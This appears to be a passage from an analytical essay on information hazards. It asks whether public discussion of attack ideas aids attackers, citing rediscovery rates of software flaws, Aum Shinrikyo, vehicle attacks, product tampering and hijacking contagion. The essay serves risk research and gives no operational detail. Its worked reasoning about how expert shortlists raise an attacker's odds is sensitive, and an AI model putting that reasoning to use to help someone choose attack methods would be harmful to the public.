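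Lunney and Johnson discuss two reasons an invention can seem more obvious than it was. The inventor may have been exceptional and found easy what would be hard for a person of ordinary skill. Or someone who already knows the solution may be using it to choose the evidence. Judges have imagined the inventor in a workshop with all the earlier publications hanging on the walls. If someone takes down all but the few that turned out to be useful, connecting those looks trivial. A speaker who says that an idea follows from three public facts has usually selected those facts in the same way.

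Patent courts therefore also look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's intuition, such as whether people had long wanted a solution and whether others had tried and failed. The rough equivalent for attacks is whether capable groups have looked for a method for years without finding this one. If they have, it is probably less obvious than it feels. This evidence is hard to find because attackers' failed searches rarely leave a record.

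Mandel's experiments are also limited, like Fischhoff's, because participants judged solutions without having to invent any. The 49% who thought a solution obvious in foresight might not have found it on their own, so even that figure may overstate how many would.

### What experts leave out

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) came closer to testing whether people notice a missing idea. The experimenters showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for causes such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, and a final branch for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full diagram, while others saw versions that left out several important branches.

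People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Their estimates implied that this figure should rise to about 47% in one shortened version, but the people who saw that version put it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing, although they would have recognised the missing causes immediately if anyone had named them.

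This is a reason to doubt that experts will think of an idea just because they have the relevant knowledge. Someone can know every component of an idea and still not notice that it is missing from their list of possibilities. This may happen to an attacker with the relevant training or to a researcher who believes they have covered the main dangers.

But the participants were estimating frequencies, which is rather different from spending months looking for new methods of attack. Hirt and Castellan (1988) offered another explanation, that people assigned some of the missing causes to the remaining branches, for example by counting a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. If they are right, the mechanics overlooked less than the figures suggest. An attacker also needs only one method that works, so even a very incomplete list may be enough.

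### The predictions before 11 September 2001

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Condoleezza Rice, then the US National Security Advisor, said "I don't think anybody could have predicted" that hijackers would use an aeroplane as a missile. Boyd reports that people soon found more than a dozen earlier references to the idea. One 1999 report had suggested that al-Qaeda might crash an aircraft into the Pentagon, CIA headquarters or the White House. The futurist Marvin Cetron says he made a similar prediction in a 1994 government report, and that the State Department removed it in case it gave terrorists an idea they might not have had on their own.

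The earlier references show that Rice was wrong, since several people had predicted it, but they don't show that the idea was obvious. The people who found them already knew what to look for, and nobody searched as carefully for all the plots that analysts had described and terrorists had never attempted. If the same files contained a dozen references to each of a hundred other plots, a reader in 2000 would have had little reason to pick out this one. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter making the same point about Pearl Harbor, that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event.

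Even if this idea did stand out, the references show only that it had occurred to people whose work was imagining threats. A dozen mentions among thousands of analysts and writers could mean that nearly all of them had thought of it but few wrote it down, or that only a dozen had thought of it. In either case, we still wouldn't know how many violent groups had the idea.

Rice's statement doesn't prove that the idea was hard to think of, either. She had an obvious reason to say that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and an official may not have heard of an idea because it stayed in another department's files.

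Cetron's story is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that attackers would think of it anyway. If his account is right, officials suppressed the idea in 1994 and al-Qaeda carried it out seven years later. But we are discussing this idea because attackers used it. Suppose officials had removed ten other ideas from the same report, and no terrorist ever thought of any of them. No attacks would have sent people back to the files, and nobody would tell the story. A collection of successful attacks therefore can't show what share of ideas attackers would have had.

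### Counting independent discoveries

A better method would start with ideas that somebody has found, whether or not anyone used them, and count how many of those ideas other people find independently within a given time. Computer security researchers have tried this with software flaws. They wanted to know whether a government that keeps a flaw secret for its own use leaves everyone else exposed, which depends on how soon someone else finds it.

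Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, approached the question indirectly. If a program contains few flaws, new discoveries should become rarer as people find and fix them. Rescorla looked for such a decline in public records and found no clear evidence of one. The supply of flaws may therefore be so large that two people seldom find the same one. This reasoning doesn't show how often they do, and on the most pessimistic reading of his data, the average time to find any particular flaw could be longer than the life of the software.

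*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, has more direct evidence. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 exploits (programs that use a flaw unknown to the software's maker) from a private group that had collected them over 14 years. They checked whether and when anyone outside the group had found and published each flaw. For a typical stockpile, outsiders disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year.

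In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) instead counted duplicate reports in data on more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including two web browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15% to 20% of such flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

If discoveries come at a constant rate, each of these figures implies an average waiting time.

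| Study | What it measured | Reported figure | Implied average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret flaws that outsiders disclosed | 5.7% in a year | 17 years |
| Ablon and Bogart | Life of an exploit before disclosure | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Duplicate reports, all software | 15–20% in a year | 4.5–6.2 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Duplicate reports, Android | 20% in 90 days | 1.1 years |

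Much of the difference comes from which flaws the researchers counted. The exploits in the RAND study belonged to specialists who wanted flaws that others would miss. The study counted an outsider's discovery only if it became public, so it would miss a second secret finder, such as an intelligence service. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were examining at once, often with similar tools and with a reward for each report. The flaws in those products were probably easier to find. But nobody can report a flaw again once the maker repairs it, so their count misses anyone who would have found it later.

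Assuming a constant rate is also a problem. The two RAND figures come from the same collection but imply quite different waits. For Android, a constant rate of 20% in 90 days would mean about 60% in a year, yet Herr and colleagues found only slightly more than 21% after 120 days. Repairs explain some of this. Another likely reason is that several people find the few easy flaws almost immediately, while the rest are hard and may take years to find. If attack ideas are similar, an average wait describes neither the easy ideas nor the hard ones, so the speaker still has to judge which kind he has, which he was trying to avoid.

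The figures still give reason to doubt the common assumption among defenders of open discussion that rediscovery is quick and nearly certain. In a field where thousands of skilled people search for flaws, often for pay, the yearly rates were between about 6% and 20%. In the earlier comparison of a five-year private defence with a three-year public one, disclosure was better only if attackers would find the idea at a rate above roughly 0.45 a year, an average wait of a little over two years, and only the Android figure is that high.

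All of these measurements predate AI models that can search code for flaws, so the rates may well be higher now. Two people who run the same model on the same program are likely to get overlapping results, even if neither has heard of the other. The models also make searching easy enough for people who previously lacked the skill. Both effects should produce more duplicates among the flaws that the models find easily, but other flaws could remain as hard to rediscover as before. Anyone who measures the new rate will have to decide what counts as an independent discovery. Two reports from one model are weak evidence that people would have thought of the flaw unaided, but an attacker who finds it with the model is just as dangerous as one who finds it without help.

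### Discoveries that several people made

Science has a longer record of independent discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will take the next step. Robert Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 17 involved four.

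Merton argued that many discoveries that seem to have only one author would have had several if the first had kept quiet, because scientists often abandon a project when they learn that someone else has published the result. This is a good argument, and it means that the historical record undercounts what people would have found anyway.

But Merton's counts are also compatible with many ideas having only one discoverer, or none. In *Little Science, Big Science*, Derek de Solla Price (1963) imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for a random apple on a tree with a thousand apples. By chance, two people would reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to Merton's counts. About 368 apples would have one person reaching for them, and another 368 would have nobody. So 58% of the discoveries that anyone made would have a single discoverer.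 Scientists don't choose problems at random, but the comparison shows that a long list of multiple discoveries is consistent with a great many that nobody duplicated.

The lists also favour ideas that many people were already seeking. Several inventors were trying to send speech along a wire and knew roughly what success would look like. Attack ideas are sometimes like this, as when several states try to build the same weapon. But the ideas that worry cautious researchers are often ones that nobody has been looking for, perhaps because they use an ordinary technology for an unusual purpose.

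Gregor Mendel's work on heredity suggests that how obvious an idea seems can depend on whether people are looking for it. Mendel presented his results in 1865, and few scientists paid attention. In 1900 several botanists reported similar findings within months of each other. The idea might have seemed obscure to someone who saw the long gap and inevitable to someone who saw only 1900. Rediscovery had become more frequent, probably because biologists had begun to ask the question that Mendel's results answered.

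### From software flaws to catastrophic ideas

These rates are likely to be much too high for catastrophic ideas, because they describe how soon anyone finds something, and most of the finders in software and science are not attackers. If a thousand researchers together rediscover a fifth of flaws in a year, the chance that a particular hostile group will find a particular flaw is far smaller than one in five. Few people want to cause a catastrophe, and fewer still do research.

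People can also underestimate how obvious an idea is. A general idea for an attack may take only a moment's thought, so it could easily occur to more people than would find a software flaw, which is specific and often technical. Counting only public rediscoveries makes an idea seem rarer than it is, because attackers don't publish theirs.

Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so the software rates can't show whether a catastrophic idea is safe or too dangerous to discuss. A speaker who claims that attackers would soon find an idea should at least be able to say which attackers are looking for something like it.

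### Asking people who don't know

A more direct test is to ask people who have not heard the idea. Camerer and colleagues had 31 students guess the first group's earnings predictions without seeing the true figures, and found no systematic bias in their guesses. The informed students' guesses were biased by what they knew. Mandel (2007), in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, similarly recommends that courts split the decision in two, so that people judge whether a solution would be obvious before they learn what the invention is. He considers this the only known way to eliminate the effect of hindsight.

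To test whether an attack idea is obvious, the researcher would describe the general problem to suitable people, give them a fixed time, and count how many produce the idea. If 12 out of 20 do so in an afternoon, that is good evidence that the idea is obvious to people like them. If none do, the result is less conclusive, because at the usual 95% confidence level as many as 14% of such people could still be able to find it. With 60 participants and no successes, the limit falls to 5%. Attackers may also have stronger motives, and months instead of an afternoon. If each of 20 independent groups has even a 5% chance of finding the idea, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

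The participants have to resemble the attackers who matter. A panel of biologists can show whether an idea is obvious to biologists, which is useful if the concern is a state programme but much less useful if it is a small group with no scientific training. The question also has to be worded carefully, because naming the relevant technology may give away the hardest part of the idea. Many participants will then succeed for the same reason that an informed juror finds an invention obvious.

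The test asks people to think about how to cause harm, so it may give some of them an idea they did not have before. A researcher can reduce this risk by using a few people he already trusts with sensitive material, or by giving a larger group a harmless problem with the same structure. The harmless problem is safer, but it requires him to judge whether the two problems are equally hard, which is difficult when he already knows the answers to both.

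Some precautions take very little effort. A researcher can write down when an idea occurred to him, what prompted it and how long he had been looking, before his memory of it changes. He can also ask a colleague who doesn't know the idea to go through a fixed set of documents and list every attack they mention. If the idea is on the list, its position will give some indication of how much it stood out. The same exercise with the files of 2000 would have put the dozen references to aircraft alongside everything else that worried analysts at the time.

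## Do attackers lack ideas?

Attackers rarely reveal which methods they considered, but they leave a record of the ones they used. If most attackers lack ideas, they should stick to familiar weapons and copy a new method soon after someone uses it in public. If they have more ideas than they use, workable methods should go unused for years because attackers dislike them, doubt they would work or can't carry them out. History has plenty of examples of both patterns.

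### Guns and bombs

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compiled from news reports and other open sources, lists 181,691 attacks between 1970 and 2017. This table sorts them by main weapon.

| Main weapon | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 92,426 | 50.9% |
| Firearms | 58,524 | 32.2% |
| Incendiary devices | 11,135 | 6.1% |
| Knives and other hand weapons | 3,655 | 2.0% |
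| Chemical, biological or radiological | 370 | 0.2% |
| Vehicles (not car bombs) | 136 | 0.1% |
| Other or unknown | 15,445 | 8.5% |

Guns and explosives account for 83% of the total. Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, had described the pattern long before in *Inside Terrorism* (1998). He wrote that terrorists are radical in their politics but conservative in their operations, and that much of their ingenuity goes into better bombs.

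Counts like these can't show whether terrorists lack other ideas. Guns and bombs are familiar and usually good enough, so a group that had thought of many alternatives might still choose them. The categories are also so broad that a bombing that used a new way to get past guards is counted like any other bombing.

Other researchers have asked why some groups change their methods. *Malevolent Creativity in Terrorist Organizations* (Gill, Horgan and colleagues, 2013) describes terrorist organisations as both imitative and innovative, and adds that researchers have modelled the imitation much more thoroughly. According to GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, Gill and the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins think innovation may begin when a group asks whether it is still satisfied with its existing tactic.

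If this is right, a group satisfied with bombs may never have looked for another method, and may start looking only when better security makes bombing fail.

In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, Adam Dolnik (2007) compared four groups that differed widely in how willing they were to try new methods. One, the Greek group 17 November, changed its methods only slowly over 27 years. Dolnik found that most innovation was gradual. Technical knowledge alone did not make a group inventive, because innovation also depended on factors such as the group's ideology, openness to new ideas and attachment to particular weapons.

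Brian Jackson's 2005 work for RAND treats innovation as organisational learning, in which a group has to acquire, interpret, pass on and store knowledge. A decision to adopt a new weapon therefore adds to the threat only if the group can carry it out. In *Aptitude for Destruction Volume II*, Jackson, Baker and colleagues (2005) applied this scheme to five groups. They chose each group for its reputation for innovation, so the cases can show how inventive groups learn but not how common such groups are.

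In *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks*, Logan, Ligon and Derrick (2019) tried to measure innovation across a large sample of attacks. They found three dimensions, which they called novelty, relevance and elegance. Roughly, these are how new an attack was, how well it served the attackers' purpose and how neatly they carried it out. A sample of attacks leaves out any idea that a group discussed and dropped.

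The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the obvious counterexample to the claim that terrorists lack imagination, although they combined two older tactics, hijacking and suicide attack. The 9/11 Commission's final report (2004) traces the plan to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was not yet a member of al-Qaeda when he proposed an early version to Osama bin Laden in 1996. Bin Laden did not commit to it until late 1998 or early 1999. So al-Qaeda got its most destructive idea from one inventive outsider, but having the idea was not enough to make the organisation act, and it left the plan unused for more than two years.

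### Where Aum Shinrikyo got its ideas

The best-documented case involving catastrophic weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, summarises its findings and adds his own assessment in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

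The cult's interest in biological weapons seems to have started when its leader, Shoko Asahara, asked his disciples what the most potent poison was. He wanted to kill a lawyer who represented members' families. One disciple named a toxin. The cult did not use it on the lawyer, but after Asahara lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary elections, he ordered his followers to obtain it.

Aum had many other ideas, most of them useless. Members were fascinated by guns that would turn people into atoms and by mirrors in space, several miles across, that would focus sunlight on the Earth. Some spent days in the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla in Serbia, looking for a machine that could cause earthquakes. The cult also bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium for nuclear weapons.

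Aum's case partly supports the argument for open discussion. The group was wealthy and had scientists among its members, and it needed only one conversation to reach the general idea, which anyone could have found in a reference book. Aum would have learned little from a public remark that some poisons are extremely potent.

The rest of Aum's list is harder to reconcile with premise 1, that people able to carry out an attack are also good at searching for one. The cult had money, land and educated members, but it could not reliably tell a practical weapon from science fiction. A knowledgeable outsider could have saved it a lot of effort by telling it which ideas to drop. Bostrom's attention hazard concerns attackers like this, who have plenty of ideas but don't know which are any good.

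Aum's biological attacks failed so completely that the authorities did not notice them at the time. As far as anyone knows, they harmed nobody. One member fell into a tank of what should have been a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. Asahara blamed the Americans, deciding that their talk of bioterrorism was a trick to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked. Bleek doubts that it was. Asahara's reaction shows that attackers may distrust what officials say in public, although al-Qaeda's leaders took similar warnings as encouragement.

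### States that search for a living

State weapons programmes are much closer to the attacker that defenders of the argument have in mind. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people over several decades, and some of them were paid to work out which agents would make good weapons, so it didn't depend on someone having an idea by chance.

States also read old publications carefully. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium by a method that the United States had used in the Second World War, abandoned as inefficient and largely declassified. Outside experts had given little thought to anyone reviving it, but the Iraqis had reviewed the options for themselves. This is good evidence that a determined state will find an idea in the open literature without a fresh public discussion. It also suggests that an idea can be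 dangerous even if experts consider it unpromising.

Even a state's military planners, whose job is to think about methods of warfare, can neglect an effective one for years in peacetime. Between the world wars, most large navies still treated the battleship as the decisive ship, and only the fighting in the Second World War settled the case for aircraft carriers. Planners look harder when a rival is threatening them, so premise 1 is probably most secure for a state that is actively building the kind of weapon under discussion.

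### Vehicle attacks and poisoned medicines

Some critics of open discussion think that many attacks have not happened simply because would-be attackers didn't think of them. Their example is vehicle attacks, in which someone drives into a crowd. Cars and trucks have been common for about a century, and using one this way requires no special training. People willing to kill passers-by have existed for at least as long. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street, probably the work of Italian anarchists, killed more than thirty people. But vehicle attacks remained rare until a wave of them began in the 2010s. The critics see no change in technology that would explain the timing, so they conclude that earlier attackers had the means and the motive but had never thought of the method.

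Their other example is from 1982, when someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago and killed seven people. The method had been available for decades. After the murders became national news, others imitated them, and sealed packaging and a new federal law soon followed. On this view, people began to exploit the weakness only when the news drew attention to it.

There were fewer copycat crimes than the hundreds that writers often mention. According to news coverage at the time, the US Food and Drug Administration received about 270 reports of suspected tampering in the month after the deaths, but considered only about 36 of them genuine. Frightened customers had started to report every odd-looking product. Even so, about 36 real cases in a month is a lot for a crime that had previously attracted little notice.

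A 1986 case shows more directly what an imitator can learn. Stella Nickell of Washington State poisoned her husband with painkiller capsules and put other poisoned packages in shops so that his death would look like the work of a random killer. A stranger bought one and died. The plan made sense only because the 1982 murders had led the public to believe in random killers who poisoned medicines.

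In 1978, four years before the Tylenol killings, people poisoned Israeli oranges on sale in European shops, apparently for political reasons. The critics can therefore claim at most that few of the people inclined to tamper with products had thought of it before 1982.

An idea can be easy to think of and still be rare among attackers, because there are a great many simple ideas. Suppose that 1,000 methods are equally easy to think of, and that a typical attacker thinks of 20 before he settles on one. The chance that any particular method is among his 20 is only 2%, so 98% of attackers don't think of it. Once an attack using that method is on the evening news, nearly all of them know about it. The figures are invented, and real attackers don't choose ideas at random, but the example shows how this can happen.

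### Hearing of an idea and seeing it work

People may copy a method because they have learned of it or because they have seen it succeed. The difference matters here because someone who discusses an idea in public tells attackers about it but doesn't show that it works.

Aircraft hijacking provides some of the best evidence. In *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), Robert Holden analysed attempts between 1968 and 1972, separating hijackers who wanted to be flown somewhere from those who demanded money. He found that successful hijackings in the United States led to further attempts of the same type, but found no such effect for unsuccessful ones.

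Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero (2005) came to a similar conclusion in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, which covers 1,101 attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003. The rate of hijacking rose after several attempts close together, but only if those attempts had succeeded. By the late 1960s, anyone who followed the news knew that people hijacked planes, so later successes could hardly have given anyone the basic idea. They probably changed what would-be hijackers thought of their chances.

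In November 1971, a man hijacked a Canadian airliner for money, intending to escape by parachute, but the crew overpowered him. Twelve days later, a man known as D. B. Cooper did much the same in the United States and disappeared with the ransom. Nobody knows whether Cooper had heard of the earlier attempt. Over the next year, more than a dozen people tried to imitate him. His success may not have been the only reason, since he also got far more publicity than the first hijacker.

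A success can teach an attacker much more than a failure. Suppose he thinks an untried method has a 5% chance of working, and is about as sure of this as if he had seen one success in 20 attempts. If the next attempt succeeds, his estimate rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5%. If it fails, his estimate falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The success nearly doubles his estimate, while the failure barely changes it. The difference is greatest for methods that nobody expects to work, which probably include many that worry people who study catastrophic risks.

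If attackers mainly copy successful attacks, only mentioning an idea may do little harm. But the evidence also casts doubt on premise 4, that discussion adds danger only by supplying a missing idea. The hijackers already had the idea and still responded to new information about it.

### Secret software flaws after disclosure

In software, some attackers have certainly had an idea before it became public. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed, so no repair exists and antivirus programs can't recognise the attack. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched for such attacks in records the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They started with publicly disclosed flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and checked whether any of those files had appeared on a customer's machine before the disclosure.

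They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to a zero-day attack. The attacks stayed secret for 312 days on average, and for up to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attackers hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, and between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files appeared each day. Some of these were repackaged copies, but Bilge and Dumitras think the main reason for the increase was that other criminals reused exploits that had already worked in real attacks.

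Attackers already knew about each of these flaws, but that was a poor guide to what happened next, because the few who knew were using the flaw sparingly against chosen targets, and thousands of others had never heard of it.

As in the earlier study of software disclosure, the rise in attacks does not measure harm, because repairs and antivirus updates must have stopped many of them. Some of the growth may have come from the original attackers, who had less reason to be discreet once the flaws were public. Bilge and Dumitras also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, and their data came only from Symantec's customers.

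Published attack code may account for part of the rise. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, an industry study, reports that flaws with published attack code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as flaws without it, and across six times as many organisations. The code may not have caused all of that difference, because researchers may prefer to write code for the flaws that are most attractive to attackers anyway. But a ready-made tool probably spreads much faster than an idea alone, and discussing only the idea would probably cause a smaller rise than the one in Symantec's records.

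### Ideas that attackers knew about and did not use

People who doubt the argument from vehicle attacks reply that the idea was available all along. Between about 2001 and 2005, journalists and bloggers wondered why terrorists did not drive into pedestrians or open fire in shopping centres, and no wave of such attacks followed. Vehicle attacks had also already happened. In 1973 a woman in Prague drove a truck into people waiting for a tram and killed eight, and in 2001 a Palestinian bus driver killed eight people at a stop near Tel Aviv.

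The commentators' experience is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose there were normally two vehicle attacks a year, and public discussion raised the rate by a tenth. It would take about 200 years of records for the extra attacks to exceed twice the ordinary random variation. So we can probably rule out a large effect, but we would not have noticed a small one. Also, few potential attackers are likely to have read those columns.

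In 2010 an online magazine produced by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen recommended vehicle attacks to sympathisers in the West. The idea reached its intended readers directly, with the approval of an organisation they admired, but few attacks followed in the next several years. In 2014 the Islamic State's spokesman called on supporters to kill Westerners by any means they had, including cars. In July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and similar attacks followed in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona within about thirteen months.

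This sequence is easier to explain if attackers already had the idea, and the method became attractive when a prestigious organisation endorsed it and someone used it to kill a great many people. The Islamic State also had more supporters in Europe than earlier groups, which would have led to more attacks of every kind. Al-Qaeda may have thought running people over was unimpressive after the attacks of 2001. Better surveillance had also made elaborate bomb plots riskier, which would have made a simple method more appealing.

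These explanations don't fully answer the critics. An attacker in the 1920s probably hadn't thought of the method, and even in 2016 some people must have learned of it from the news. But anyone who cites vehicle attacks as evidence that public discussion is dangerous has to explain why the magazine had so little effect when the Nice attack seems to have had so much.

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Michael Horowitz examined why some terrorist groups took up suicide attacks and others never did. Hezbollah's suicide attacks in Lebanon in 1983 were news around the world, so the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA must have known about the tactic. Both groups had members who could build bombs, but neither adopted it.

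Horowitz's explanation is that the tactic costs little money but requires a group to change how it recruits, trains and thinks about its members, which is difficult for an old group with settled habits. Groups with direct links to earlier adopters were more likely to take it up. For example, in December 1992 Israel deported about 400 Islamist activists to southern Lebanon, where they had contact with Hezbollah, and Hamas carried out its first suicide bombing the following spring.

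Hamas had surely heard of suicide bombing before 1992, so the contact with Hezbollah must have given it something more, such as practical advice or confidence that the tactic was legitimate. A public article describing a tactic is a poor substitute for months spent with people who have used it.

Attackers may also ignore a deadly idea because they don't want to kill as many people as possible. About half of the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database killed nobody. Brian Jenkins remarked in the 1970s that terrorists want many people watching, not many dead. Gwern Branwen goes further in his essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, arguing that terrorists neglect so many easy ways of doing damage that damage can't be their main purpose. He thinks they often want comradeship. The political scientist Max Abrahms argues for a similar view in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008).

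If most terrorists want comradeship, telling them about a more destructive method would change little. But the same behaviour could come from a lack of imagination. In that case, people who hear of a deadlier method may try it, which is a reason not to publicise it. The muted reaction to the 2010 magazine is some evidence for the first explanation, but the Tylenol imitators, who had no organisation and no comrades to impress, suggest that the second applies to some people.

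### Skill as the obstacle

Many specialists think attackers who want weapons that could kill very large numbers of people lack skill rather than ideas. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) makes this case in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which compares several state programmes with Aum's. She emphasises tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Soviet scientists who moved production of a weapon to another site needed years to make it work, even with written instructions and help from experienced colleagues. She also found that secrecy and poor management often stopped people from sharing what they knew.

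Aum's experience is consistent with her account. Richard Danzig, who led the study of the cult, said when presenting it that "you need to have a hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, whereas people with appropriate training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), which reports his remarks, notes that the cult's leading biologist had trained on viruses, not bacteria. The cult's nerve agent killed 20 people in two attacks. Bleek thinks the cult's biological weapons would have failed at several later stages even if it had overcome the first obstacle.

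Defenders of open discussion can cite this evidence, because the number of people who have an idea matters less if nearly everyone who tries it will fail.

But an idea can still be dangerous when attackers lack skill. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has four difficult stages and a group has a 30% chance of getting through each. Its chance of completing all four is 0.8%. If the group has only a 50% chance of thinking of the attack on its own, the overall chance of success is 0.4%, and telling the group about the attack doubles that to 0.8%. For an attack that would kill a million people, the increase amounts to about 4,000 expected deaths.

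The skill barrier protects only against methods that require skill. Driving into a crowd requires almost none, so little stops people once they want to use that method. The barrier may also weaken if new tools, including AI models, help novices through the difficult stages.

Failure doesn't always make attackers give up. Aum repeatedly returned to biological weapons and dismantled its facilities when it feared a police raid. It pursued chemical weapons at the same time, until it had one that worked. Danzig said that a cult may waste years on strange projects and then succeed with one, and he compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette.

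### From small attacks to catastrophic ones

Most of this evidence comes from attacks that killed few people or none, and it applies to some potential perpetrators of a catastrophe more than others. The people who copied vehicle attacks and product tampering were mainly individuals with little training. Their failure to think of a simple method is weak evidence about what a state laboratory would overlook. It is better evidence about small groups and lone actors, but they are the attackers least able to cause a catastrophe, at least while doing so takes rare skills.

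Forecasts made after Aum's attacks offer a rough test of whether attackers lacked ideas. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American officials and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Politicians, journalists and novelists then spent years describing such attacks in public. About a quarter of a century later, no terrorist group had carried out the kind of attack predicted. Terrorists must have known that such weapons existed, so a lack of skill or motive is a better explanation. This supports the defenders' view that repeating a widely known general idea adds little.

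The same record concerns broad classes of weapon that everyone had heard of, so it is no guide to ideas that have had no such publicity. If an unfamiliar use of some ordinary technology requires little skill, it is more like the vehicle attacks and the poisoned medicines than like Aum's programme, and the long absence of mass-casualty attacks gives no reassurance about it.

Catastrophic attacks also differ from smaller ones in having few or no successes to copy. Much of the spread of hijackings and vehicle attacks seems to have depended on somebody succeeding first. Without an earlier success, an attacker who wants to know whether a catastrophic method would work has to rely on theory, his own experiments or the opinion of people who seem to know. This makes a wave of copycat attacks less likely before the first attack, and it gives more weight to what experts say.

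## What does it add when an expert says an idea would work?

An endorsement, meaning a credible statement or demonstration that an idea would work, can be very useful to an attacker who has more ideas than he can try.

### Choosing among fifty ideas

Suppose an attacker knows fifty ideas, exactly one of which would work, and can try only two. If he picks at random, his chance of success is 4%. Then an expert publishes the five ideas that worry her most, and the working idea is among them. If he now picks two of those five at random, his chance rises to 40%, even though all five were already on his list.

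Experts make mistakes, so suppose instead that the shortlist contains the working idea only half the time. An attacker who relies on the shortlist then has a 20% chance, still five times what he had before. An expert who is usually wrong can therefore help him, as long as the shortlist contains the working idea more than 10% of the time, which is how often five ideas drawn at random would contain it.

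How useful a shortlist is depends on how many ideas the attacker can try. In this table, an attacker with a shortlist tries the ideas on it first and then picks at random from the rest.

| Ideas he can try | No shortlist | Shortlist contains the working idea | Shortlist contains it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 100% | 56% |
| 25 | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

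An expert's judgement saves only time for a state programme that can test all fifty ideas. A small group with one or two attempts gains the most, if it has the skill to carry out the idea the expert picks. The table also leaves out people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack. Someone who thinks a 4% chance of success isn't worth the risk of prison may decide that a 40% chance is.

The attention hazard can arise even if the expert doesn't single out particular ideas. Bostrom observes that if defenders talk mostly about one class of weapon, an adversary may conclude that this class is the most promising one to search. In the example, if the class covers ten of the fifty ideas, including the one that works, the attacker's chance rises to 20%. Bostrom also suggests that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much can be done with it.

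### Mention, concern and demonstration

An attacker who comes across a bare mention of an idea, as in a thriller, learns only that somebody thought of it. If an expert expresses concern, he learns that a knowledgeable person takes it seriously. If there is a demonstration, he learns that somebody has done it, or has done the part that people doubted. A successful experiment is much harder to dismiss than an expert, whom he can call a publicity seeker or suspect of a trick, as Aum Shinrikyo's leader did when American officials talked about bioterrorism.

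A message from 1999 suggests that expressing concern about a weapon can draw attackers' attention to it. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, told the group's military chief that "we only became aware of" biological weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy they were to make. An American journalist found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

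He probably meant that the warnings persuaded al-Qaeda's leaders that such weapons were within their reach. The leaders had almost certainly heard of these weapons already, since Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway was news everywhere and, according to Pita and Gunaratna, al-Qaeda had a committee on weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that one of the warnings was a 1997 television appearance by the US defence secretary. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Tokyo attack, which would make it a response to a demonstration rather than to a warning. Both the warnings and the attack may have played a part.

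The programme achieved little. It began with a budget of a few thousand dollars, its first scientist could not get the materials he wanted, and al-Qaeda had to abandon its laboratory after the American-led invasion of late 2001. The warnings changed what the group tried to do but did not teach it any of the skills it needed.

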